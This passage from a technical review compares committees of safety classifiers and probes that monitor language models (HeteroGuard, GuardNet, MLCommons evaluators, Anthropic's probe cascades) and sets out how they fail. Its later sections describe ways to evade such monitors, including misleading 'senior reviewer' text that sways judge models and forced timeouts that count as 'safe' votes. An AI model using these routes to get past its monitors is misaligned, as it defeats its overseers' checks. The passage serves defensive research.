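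A better test compares the copies with the mixed committees at the same false alarm rate. Ignoring a random third or so of the copies' flags on GLM-4-9B-Chat would lower their false alarm rate from 5.4% to 3.5%, the same as the mixed committees' rate, and the copies would then catch 32.1% of harmful responses. The mixed committees caught 43.6%, so flagging less often doesn't explain their whole gain. On GLM-4-32B, the mixed committees' advantage is much smaller, at 41.4% to 37.7%. On phi-4, the copies would still be ahead, by 27.7% to 21.6%.

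Discarding flags at random is a weak baseline, though, because requiring all three copies to agree on each flag would also reduce the number of flags and would probably lose fewer correct ones.

The medians add some uncertainty because each column's median was taken separately, so the three figures in a row may come from different committees. On GLM-4-9B-Chat, a committee with the median precision of 52.5% that caught the median 43.6% of harmful responses would have an F1 of 47.6, but the median F1 was 42.2, lower than the copies' 46.4. Results also varied widely. The middle half of the 20 committees had false alarm rates between 1.9% and 5.5% on GLM-4-9B-Chat, and between 5.4% and 18.6% on Qwen3-14B.

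Part of that variation comes from how strict each judge is. Chen and colleagues describe GLM-4 and Mistral as more sensitive judges and Qwen3 and Phi-3 as conservative ones, and note that committees with several sensitive judges tend to catch more and raise more false alarms. This makes it hard to credit variety for the results, because replacing two copies of Llama with Phi-3 and Qwen3 makes the committee both more varied and stricter. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed to test three copies of each of the six judges and compare every mixed committee with copies of its own members, but Llama was the only judge it tested this way.

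The study also does not compare any mixed committee with its own best member at equal false alarm rates. Llama Guard 3 was tested as a single classifier, but it was not a member of any committee, and its performance varied a lot between chat models. It raised false alarms on 6.8% of safe responses from GLM-4-9B-Chat and 0.6% of those from Qwen3.5-9B. Repeated runs of a model tend to repeat its mistakes, so comparing the ten committees that include Llama with three copies of Llama is close to comparing them with one member. But Llama may not be the best member of those committees, and the table combines their results with those of the ten committees without it.

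One of the study's examples shows how a different judge can help. A user asked phi-4 for a story about a girl who fights a sexist boy, and the response dwelt on his humiliation. All three copies of Llama voted "safe". In a committee of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma, the other two flagged the story and outvoted Llama. The reference label was "harmful", so the mixed committee corrected an error that more runs of Llama probably would not have corrected.

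### Vote counts and labels in HeteroGuard

Chen and colleagues found that the share of harmful responses rose with each additional flag, from zero to three, when averaged over all committees and chat models. They suggest logging responses with one flag, sending those with two to a stronger reviewer, and applying the strictest measures to those with three. This is probably the most practical use of such a committee, because a majority vote of small judges missed half or more of the harmful responses on four of the five chat models. Chen and colleagues call the committee a triage tool rather than a complete guardrail.

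Their highest reported lift, which measures how well the flags concentrate harm, is about 16 on GLM-4-9B-Chat. This can't be right as printed, because 8% of the responses were harmful and even perfect precision would give a lift of only about 12.5. A lift of 16 would be possible on GLM-4-32B, where fewer than 4% of the responses were harmful.

There is a similar problem in the check of the labels. A second large model labelled 100 of the responses, although the figure that reports the result is headed "human validation". According to that figure, the two models agreed that 91 responses were safe and 8 were harmful, and they disagreed on 1. Chance agreement with these totals would be 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09, or 84.4%, so Cohen's kappa is

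$$\kappa=\frac{0.99-0.844}{1-0.844}\approx 0.94$$

Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.795, which would fit a different set of counts, with 97 responses that both models called safe, 2 that both called harmful and 1 on which they disagreed. Agreement is 99% under either set of counts. The check is weak evidence that Qwen3-235B recognises harm reliably if it included eight or nine harmful responses, and almost no evidence if it included only two or three.

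Qwen3-8B, a judge on half of the mixed committees, also belongs to the same model family as Qwen3-235B, one of the two labelling models. None of the three Llamas in the baseline shares a family with either labelling model. All the judges and both labelling models received the same instruction. Any mistakes that Qwen3-8B shares with Qwen3-235B would favour the mixed committees somewhat.

### MLCommons' evaluators and their error rates

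MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses committees to grade chat models. For AILuminate v1.0, a safety benchmark released in December 2024, it considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's Aegis guard as members, along with general Llama and Mistral models given written instructions. It fine-tuned candidates on responses each labelled by three people. It chose the combination mainly for a low rate of false "safe" verdicts and for repeatable results, and accepted a high rate of false "unsafe" verdicts in return.

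It keeps the final members and the rule for combining them secret, because a developer could otherwise run the same committee as a filter in front of a model and get a perfect score without making the model much safer. This is a good reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the committee beats its best member.

Error rates are available for a later evaluator, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* to test eight open-weight models with plain harmful requests and with versions rewritten as jailbreaks. The evaluator first looks for a refusal and decodes any response in a cipher or unusual format. It then scores the response from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score counts as a violation. Maple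 and colleagues call the evaluator an ensemble, but they withhold its models and how it combines their judgments, so it may not be a vote in the sense used here.

On 859 human-labeled responses, the evaluator passed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. A flag therefore raises the odds of a violation by a factor of only 2.2. If 10% of responses were violations, four out of five flags would be false alarms. Maple and colleagues chose this ensemble as the best balance among those they tried and tuned it to keep missed violations low.

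They used the same 859 responses to compare the candidates, so the two error rates may be too favourable. The labels also have weaknesses. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and their final judgments agreed well (0.88), but only one person labelled each of the rest. Two of the benchmark's attacks came too late to be included.

The evaluator's false alarm rate must be lower on the benchmark than the 37.9% measured on the 859 labelled responses. If it flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses and most of the violating ones, it would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but it flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. The labelled responses must therefore have been harder to judge, or otherwise different, and there is little reason to assume that the 16.4% miss rate carries over either. An operator who uses error rates from a committee's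 validation set can make the same check by comparing them with the share of traffic that the committee flags.

Maple and colleagues caution against reading the benchmark's percentages as precise, but consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades, which divide a model's violation rate by that of a reference model. Division doesn't remove the error from false alarms, however. If the evaluator misses 16.4% of violations and falsely flags 10% of acceptable responses, a reference model that violates 5% of the time would get a measured rate of 13.7%, and a model that violates 10% of the time would get 17.4%. The second model violates twice as often, but its measured rate is only 27% higher, so the benchmark would grade it "Good" instead of "Fair". A committee tuned to miss very few violations can therefore be a poor way to rank models, even if it is a sensible filter.

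### GuardNet's precise member and sensitive member

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) combines three small neural networks, each with about 15 million parameters, to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input). The cautious one, v3, raises few false alarms. The more sensitive one, v9, caught every jailbreak in the team's own test set but raises more false alarms. The third sorts prompts into 14 types of attack and one harmless type, and contributes one minus its probability for "harmless".

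GuardNet averages its three members' probabilities and flags a prompt when the average reaches 0.65, although the team calls this third contribution a binary vote. If v3 gives a prompt a probability of 0.05, the other two have to average at least 0.95 to get it flagged. When v3, the precise member, is confident that a prompt is safe, it can therefore almost block a flag by itself, which may be why the design controls false alarms. An earlier ensemble without a precise member had a false alarm rate of 33% and an F1 of 0.78, worse than v9 alone.

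On the team's set of 50 synthetic prompts, GuardNet reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for v3 and 0.81 for v9. With so few prompts, the lead over v3 amounts to a few items. It also depends on the threshold. At the usual 0.5, GuardNet's F1 was 0.77, below v3's. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the set partly overlaps with known attack patterns and describe it as a feasibility test.

The result was much weaker on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public jailbreak benchmark that the team had kept out of development. GuardNet's best F1 was 0.714, at a threshold of 0.80, where it caught 85% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. The team found that threshold by trying many on the same 200 prompts, so even this F1 is somewhat optimistic. The F1 of v3 was 0.667, the same score a classifier would get by flagging every prompt in a half-harmful set.

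Averaging helped with ranking. GuardNet's AUC on these 200 prompts was 0.747, compared with 0.650 for v3. This is evidence that the combination ranks prompts better than v3, but the comparison doesn't include the other two members.

Two general models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.81 on the same prompts. GuardNet's advantage is speed. It takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than those models on the same hardware.

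### Probes combined with text classifiers

HeteroGuard's judges all read the same text, and so do GuardNet's networks. A probe gives a committee different information because it uses the protected model's activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tested such a combination on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get a model to provide information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

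Anthropic tested two text classifiers and a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The larger text classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about a third of its size. Anthropic set the threshold for each classifier and each combination so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and measured how often a harmful response got through without being flagged at any point.

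At a refusal rate of about 1.4%, the probe alone let through fewer harmful responses than the smaller text classifier and nearly as few as the larger one. The probe and the larger classifier together let through the fewest of any pair, and substantially fewer than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. Since the refusal rate was the same throughout, these gains can't come from flagging more ordinary conversations.

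This is probably because the probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. Different training data can't explain the lower correlation, because Anthropic had trained the probe on part of the same data, with labels from another of its text classifiers. The result supports choosing committee members that receive different information, although the correlation between scores is only indirect evidence of whether classifiers miss the same cases.

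For each pair, Anthropic took a weighted average of the two logits (scores before their conversion to probabilities) rather than a vote. It chose the weight that let through the fewest attacks on the test set, which favours the combinations. For the probe and the larger classifier, though, equal weights were nearly as good as the best ones, so the choice of weight probably explains little of that pair's gain. A vote between two classifiers could follow only two rules, flagging when either one flags or only when both do, and the study tested neither.

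The refusal rates match only on WildChat. Anthropic found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A chemistry service that adopted the combination could therefore see a false alarm rate above 0.1%, and would need to match the rates on its own users' requests.

Anthropic's production system runs the probe on every exchange and calls the text classifier only if the probe's score is high enough. The final score then gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If the probe scores a harmful exchange as clearly harmless, the exchange never reaches the classifier, so the classifier can't correct the error. The system needs about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage version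 with two text classifiers and no probe.

In attack tests, people found one serious weakness in the production system in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier two-stage version. Anthropic reports these as 0.005 and 0.009 per thousand attempts, and the production system's rate is the lowest of its four systems. But if both systems had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the production system about half the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models. The tests therefore show that the production system, which needs less compute, was still robust, but they don't show that adding the probe made it more robust.

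Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade passes items below the lower threshold, flags items above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Its miss rate is the share of unsafe items that the probe clears, plus the share that the probe refers to the language model and the language model then misses. If the probe clears 3% of unsafe items and refers 27%, and the language model misses a fifth of those referred, the cascade misses 3% + 5.4% = 8.4%. The language model can correct the probe only on cases between the thresholds. Widening that range gives it more of the probe's mistakes to correct, but also takes more computation and gives it more chances to make mistakes of its own.

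### Separate errors for a probe and text monitors

At Reflection AI, Alfano and colleagues measured a probe and several text monitors on the same items but did not combine them. Their figures still put limits on what a committee could achieve. One test used 1,000 harmful requests about cyberattack techniques and 750 harmless security requests, with thresholds fixed beforehand on other data:

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
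|---|---|---|
| Probe | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 2.3% |

The probe caught more harmful requests than any other classifier but also raised the most false alarms. Overall, at low false alarm rates, all three text monitors separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probe. In long agent sessions, the probe had performed far better than Kimi K3. The best member of a committee of these classifiers would therefore depend on whether users send single requests or run long agent tasks.

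If a flag from either the probe or DeepSeek were enough, the pair would miss between none and 21.3% of the harmful requests. The upper figure would be no improvement on the better of the two classifiers alone. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 5.4%. Its false alarm rate would be between 5.7% and 8.0%. If both had to flag a request, the false alarm rate would be at most 2.3%, but the pair would miss at least 25.2% of the harmful requests. Publishing both classifiers' verdicts on each request would show how many harmful requests they both miss, and therefore the exact miss rate under the either-flag rule, without a new experiment.

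A second committee member would add few false alarms on ordinary work. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, so a committee that acted on either flag would have stopped at most 0.59%. The comparison is rough because the probe scored every token as it arrived, while Kimi K3 classified whole sessions using a separate threshold.

### The results side by side

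The table also includes four committees from earlier sections: Kohli's nine language models, the stacked jailbreak safeguards, Singh and colleagues' image detectors, and MagicSchool's repeated judge. Each arrow points from the comparison system to the committee.

| Members | Rule | Compared with | Misses | False alarms | Best member beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: three small judges, on GLM-4-9B-Chat | 2 of 3 | Three copies of Llama 3.1 | 50.4% → 56.4% | 5.4% → 3.5% | Not tested |
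| The same, on Qwen3-14B | 2 of 3 | Three copies of Llama 3.1 | 62.1% → 50.5% | 4.8% → 10.8% | Not tested |
| Maple and colleagues: undisclosed models | Undisclosed | Human labels | 16.4% | 37.9% | No result published |
| Neves and colleagues: three small networks | Average of probabilities | One member, v3, on 200 prompts | 15% at the best F1 | 53% at the best F1 | Beat v3 in ranking; others not tested |
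| *Constitutional Classifiers++*: probe and text classifier | Weighted average of scores | Each alone | Substantially fewer | Held at 0.1% | Yes, with weights tuned on the test data |
| The same study: two text classifiers | Weighted average of scores | Each alone | Modestly fewer | Held at 0.1% | Yes, with the same caution |
| Kohli: nine language models | Majority | Best judge on four datasets | Only accuracy compared | Only accuracy compared | On one dataset, by 0.2 points |
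| Six stacked jailbreak safeguards | Any one can stop a request | Strongest safeguard | 65% → 57% | Not matched | On misses only |
| Singh and colleagues: five image-detector scores | Majority | Best detector | Only accuracy compared | Only accuracy compared | No, 9.2 points worse |
| MagicSchool: one judge run three times | Unanimity | One run, same criteria | Not measured | All flags fell by about 40% | Not tested |

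## How a committee's advantage can disappear in use

A fair test measures a committee on fixed items while every classifier is working. In use, the classifiers may all receive the same misleading text before voting, or one may stop returning verdicts. The traffic and the suppliers' models also change. Any of these can cancel the gain from voting, and the committee's verdicts may still look normal.

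### When every member reads the same wrong verdict

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested how a committee's members respond to other reviewers' answers. Six open-weight language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, judged 200 items from each of six safety datasets. In the first round, each model judged an item alone. In the second, it judged the item again after reading a message with the answers of six other reviewers, whom Hu and Qu had invented. In the main test, all six invented reviewers gave the wrong label, and in a control they all abstained. The committee flagged an item when at least four of its six models did.

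These are the false alarm rates on safe items:

| What the members had read | Average member | Committee | Committee, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six reviewers abstaining | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six reviewers wrongly answering "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

A vote reduces false alarms only while most members' false-alarm rates are below the required share of votes, here two-thirds. The wrong answers raised the rates above that share, so the vote did worse than the average member. Qwen2.5-32B mostly kept to its own verdicts, but the other models outvoted it.

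After the members read the wrong answers, the committee did exactly as badly as independent members with the same error rates would. Members that are wrong on almost every safe item can outvote the rest even if their errors are uncorrelated, so an operator would not have detected this failure by measuring error correlation.

The average member's miss rate rose from 8.2% when the invented reviewers abstained to 22.1% when they called harmful items safe, but the committee's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Models whose control verdict differed from the reviewers' label switched to that label 75.3% of the time when it was "unsafe" and 16.8% of the time when it was "safe".

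The risk depends on which models are in the committee. Qwen2.5-7B followed the reviewers in both directions more than 95% of the time. When a single "senior reviewer" declared a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B reversed 75.8%, while Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B reversed none. A committee made up mostly of models like Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B could miss many harmful items under the same pressure.

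Most of the models are small and from 2024 or earlier, and having all six reviewers wrong is an extreme case. But fewer wrong answers also had an effect. In a test on two of the datasets, Qwen2.5-7B changed 29% of safe verdicts to "unsafe" when one reviewer was wrong, up from 6%.

### Voting before discussion

Members should vote before they see one another's verdicts, and the operator should store those first votes. The influence of other members' verdicts is harder to correct afterwards. When Hu and Qu told Qwen2.5-7B to think independently, it restored only 44% of the verdicts it had changed. Even a second round that showed members no opinions doubled the committee's false alarms, though the study doesn't separate the effect of asking again from the effect of mentioning other reviewers.

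Some systems deliberately have judges discuss a case. *SLMJury* (2026) describes a debate procedure in which three judges first give separate verdicts, then read one another's and revise their own until all three agree or five rounds have passed. Agreement reached only after debate is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate votes. An operator can still count the first verdicts as the vote and use the discussion only to help a human reviewer.

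Members can also influence one another less visibly, for example when a second classifier's prompt includes the first one's verdict, or when all members read a summary that one of them wrote. Separate prompts prevent this, but every member still has to read the item, which may contain misleading text such as a claim that a senior reviewer has approved it. A rule or statistical filter doesn't respond to such a claim, so it may be a useful member here, although Hu and Qu tested only language models.

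### A member stuck on one verdict

A broken member can keep voting. If one of five members always votes "safe", a 3-of-5 rule for flagging content needs "unsafe" votes from three of the four working members. If the broken member always votes "unsafe", the rule needs only two of the four. In the worked example, the first fault raises misses from 5.8% to 18.1%, and the second raises false alarms from 0.86% to 5.2%.

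If *a* members of a *k*-of-*n* committee are stuck on "safe" and *b* are stuck on "unsafe", the committee flags an item when at least *k* − *b* of the other *n* − *a* − *b* members vote "unsafe". With a 3-of-5 rule, two members stuck on "safe" would leave three who must all vote "unsafe" to flag an item, and the committee would miss 48.8% of unsafe items. If two were stuck on "unsafe" instead, any one of the other three could flag an item, and the committee would flag 27.1% of safe items.

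Nuclear engineers plan for times when one member of a voting system is out of service. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a reactor that shuts down when any two of four measuring channels detect a problem. Engineers can bypass one channel for testing and still have a 2-of-3 rule. With only three channels, they would put the tested one in its "shut down" state, which leaves a 1-of-2 rule, so a false signal from either remaining channel could stop the reactor.

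B&WOG, an association of companies that operate Babcock & Wilcox reactors, compared two ways of handling a broken channel in a four-channel system. It concluded that bypassing the channel and requiring two of the other three to vote for a shutdown is safer than counting the broken channel as a vote to shut down, because under the second rule one false signal from the other three would cause a shutdown. An operator of safety classifiers should also decide in advance how to handle a missing classifier.

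### Equal and unequal votes under single faults

A member with more weight does more damage when it fails. In an earlier example, one member is right 90% of the time and four are each right 70% of the time. If the strong member starts labelling every item "safe", the miss rate rises from 11.0% to 34.8% with an equal vote and from 8.3% to 76.0% with a weighted vote. The weighted vote's rate rises more because all four of the other members must now flag an item to outweigh the broken one.

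Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (*Silent Blindness*, 2026) simulated such faults in hardware malware detectors, which are small classifiers built into a chip that use the processor's counts of events during execution to detect malicious programs. They either fixed one decision at a constant value or flipped one bit of a stored number, then retested the detector on 7,400 recorded cases. They counted a fault as critical if it caused the share of malware caught to fall by at least 5 percentage points.

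They compared single detectors with two kinds of ten-member committee. Bagging trains each member on a different resample of the data and gives them equal votes. AdaBoost trains members one after another and gives them unequal weights. The table shows the share of tested faults that were critical for some of the detectors that use four event counters:

| Type of detector | Single | AdaBoost | Bagging |
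|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Decision stump (a single yes-or-no test) | 35.3% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 22.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| J48 decision tree | 3.9% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Hoeffding tree | 2.9% | 4.1% | 0% |

Bagging had no critical faults in any of the 13 completed comparisons with four counters. AdaBoost usually helped too, but it made the Hoeffding tree more fragile. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues attribute the difference to AdaBoost's weighted voting, in which a fault in a heavily weighted member can still change the verdict. The two methods also train their members differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weights.

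Giving each member an equal vote limits the damage from a faulty member but doesn't remove it. With ten independent members like those in the worked example and six flags required, one member stuck on "safe" would raise misses from 3.3% to 8.6%, which would count as critical. Bagging probably did better because its members are the same kind of classifier trained on similar data and usually agree, so few verdicts depend on one vote. A committee of unlike safety classifiers may therefore be more sensitive to single faults than these detectors were. However, similarity between members doesn't protect against a mistake they all make.

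### Missing votes and ties

Missing votes are common enough that a committee needs a rule for handling them. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 open-weight models score responses. On average, 0.6% of the outputs were unreadable on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. For the smallest model, the share reached 33% on multilingual prompts.

Jain and colleagues cut the share of missing votes in their committee of 14 judges from 9.7% to 3.5% by standardising labels and matching slightly altered text. As a result, the majority vote's largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points.

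Missing votes can also be concentrated on harmful items. Leong asked reasoning models, which write hidden working before they answer, for a risk score under a limit on the total number of tokens. OpenAI's o3 returned a valid score for half of the harmless prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but for half of the harmful prompts with an attack suffix only at 117. At a limit between these, o3 would fail to return a score more often for those harmful prompts than for the harmless ones. The two groups of prompts also differed in length, so harmfulness may not be the cause.

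Leong's software at first recorded empty answers as the highest risk score. Largely for this reason, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as maximally dangerous in a screening with a 16-token limit. If the software had recorded empty answers as zero, the same models would have seemed to rate every prompt as safe.

The stored code for a missing vote should also give the reason, such as a timeout, a refusal or unreadable output. After one retry, the committee can apply a threshold that the operator has set for the number of votes it actually has. The table gives the cheapest thresholds for the worked example, with 1% of items unsafe:

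| Votes received | Flags needed if a miss equals 20 false alarms | Flags needed if a miss equals 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

When fewer than three votes arrive, holding the item for another check is usually better than relying on one or two classifiers. The table assumes that votes go missing at random. If a classifier fails more often on harmful items, a missing vote from it is some evidence of harm, and the threshold should be lower. If the system counts missing votes as "safe", an attacker who can make a classifier time out gains a "safe" vote.

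A k-of-n rule has no ties, because the number of flags either reaches k or doesn't. Ties can arise when an operator specifies only "a majority" and an even number of members vote. Hu and Qu's committee cleared items on a three-to-three split, while *SLMJury* returns "undefined" when neither label has a majority. In the worked example, where 1% of items are unsafe, an item that splits four members evenly has about a 3% chance of being unsafe, roughly three times the average. As with any other threshold, whether to hold such items depends on how much harm a miss would do.

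### When the traffic or a model changes

Measured error rates and correlations apply to the items and model versions tested. One guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19% when *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* switched to a second family of attack prompts. A new topic may also be hard for several members at once.

Replacing a model with a newer one may weaken a committee. Hu and Qu ran a smaller version of their test on four OpenAI models and measured how often each changed a correct "safe" verdict to "unsafe" after reading the wrong answers. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini changed 88% of these verdicts, GPT-4.1 mini 12% and GPT-5.4 mini 58%. An operator who upgraded from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4 mini could lose much of the committee's resistance to shared text.

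When a supplier changes a model, the operator should run the new version on the stored labelled items and replace that member's column in the vote table. The operator can then recalculate miss rates, false alarm rates, correlations and removal scores without rerunning the other members. Changing one thing at a time is best, but MagicSchool changed its criteria, some judge models and its voting rule together.

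### What an operator can watch without labels

Labels for live traffic usually arrive late or not at all, but the votes themselves are available immediately:

| Quantity | What a change may indicate | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's flag rate | A stuck member, a new model version or different traffic | Whether the flags are correct |
| Disagreement between each pair | Two members have started to judge items differently | Which member is wrong |
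| Share of items where one vote could change the verdict | More borderline items, or more exposure to a single fault | Whether close votes go the right way |

A stuck member is the easiest problem to find. In the worked example, each member flags 10.7% of traffic, so 40 items in a row without a flag would happen by chance about 1% of the time. For a member that normally flags one item in a thousand, a run would have to reach about 4,600 items to be equally unlikely. Sending that member a known unsafe item at regular intervals would reveal the problem much faster.

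A member that has become less accurate is much harder to detect. Suppose 1% of items are unsafe and the member flags 10% of safe items. If the share of unsafe items it catches falls from 80% to 40%, its flag rate falls only from 10.7% to 10.3%, because nearly all its flags are false alarms. A rise in the flag rate from 10.7% to 11.4% is also ambiguous, because it could mean that unsafe items have doubled to 2% of traffic or that the member now flags 10.7% of safe items.

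Monitoring scores instead of votes has similar limits. Leong's monitor compared recent scores with a stored reference sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five kinds of source, including code and creative writing. The monitor therefore has to be calibrated on traffic as varied as the real traffic.

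The monitor can also fail when an attack fools a member. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts that an attack had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores detected the change in only 2 of 40 runs, because low scores are normal for safe traffic. The monitor on Llama Guard 3, which the attack had not targeted, detected it in 14 of 40. Monitoring every member is therefore better than monitoring only one, but it still misses most such attacks.

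Under a 3-of-5 rule, a single vote can change the result only when two or three classifiers flag an item, and an operator can send those items for a stronger check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that runs a logic-checking program when five language models split three to two. This can correct mistakes in close votes but not unanimous ones, which don't trigger the check.

### Errors that all members share

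If two committee members disagree on 12% of items, at least one of them must have an error rate of 6% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole sets of answers. On 25 comparisons of chatbot responses, the totals of two graders' verdicts were enough to prove that at least one grader was below 50% accuracy on some label, whatever the correct answers were. The method couldn't identify which grader, and it can never prove that graders who agree are right.

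Some statistical methods estimate each member's accuracy from the votes alone. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that the estimates from one such method approach the true values as the data grow, but the proof assumes independent errors. Members that share mistakes agree more often, so such a method can overestimate their accuracy.

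*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often three small language models made unanimous mistakes when judging factual claims with an altered number or name. All three accepted the same false claim 3.13 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent for altered numbers, and 18.13 times as often for altered names. The average phi was nearly the same, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names.

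Unanimous mistakes can make up most of a committee's misses. In the earlier example with a phi of 0.4, a majority vote of five members misses 11.5% of unsafe items, and 8% of unsafe items get no flags. A reviewer who checked only split votes would never see about 70% of the misses. Some of the labelling budget has to go to items that every member cleared, but random sampling finds few errors among them. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, a thousand of these items would contain about one unsafe item.

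Known unsafe items make a regular check more affordable. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues give the approximate number of labelled items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size ε in an error rate p, at the 5% significance level:

$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a committee that misses 5% of unsafe items, detecting a change of 5 percentage points in the miss rate takes about 150 unsafe items, and detecting a change of 2 points takes about 930. Finding 930 unsafe items in random traffic would mean labelling around 93,000 items. Using a stored set avoids that labelling, but the set won't contain new kinds of attack, so the operator has to keep adding recent cases from user reports and attack tests.

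Zhou and Lin used a labelled sample to decide when not to trust the judges' agreement. If the judges' mistakes on the sample overlapped heavily, the same judges rechecked every accepted claim against a trusted reference text. In their tests, no unanimous mistakes remained when the references were correct. A finding of low risk can become outdated when the claims change, so they recommend repeating the labelled check periodically.
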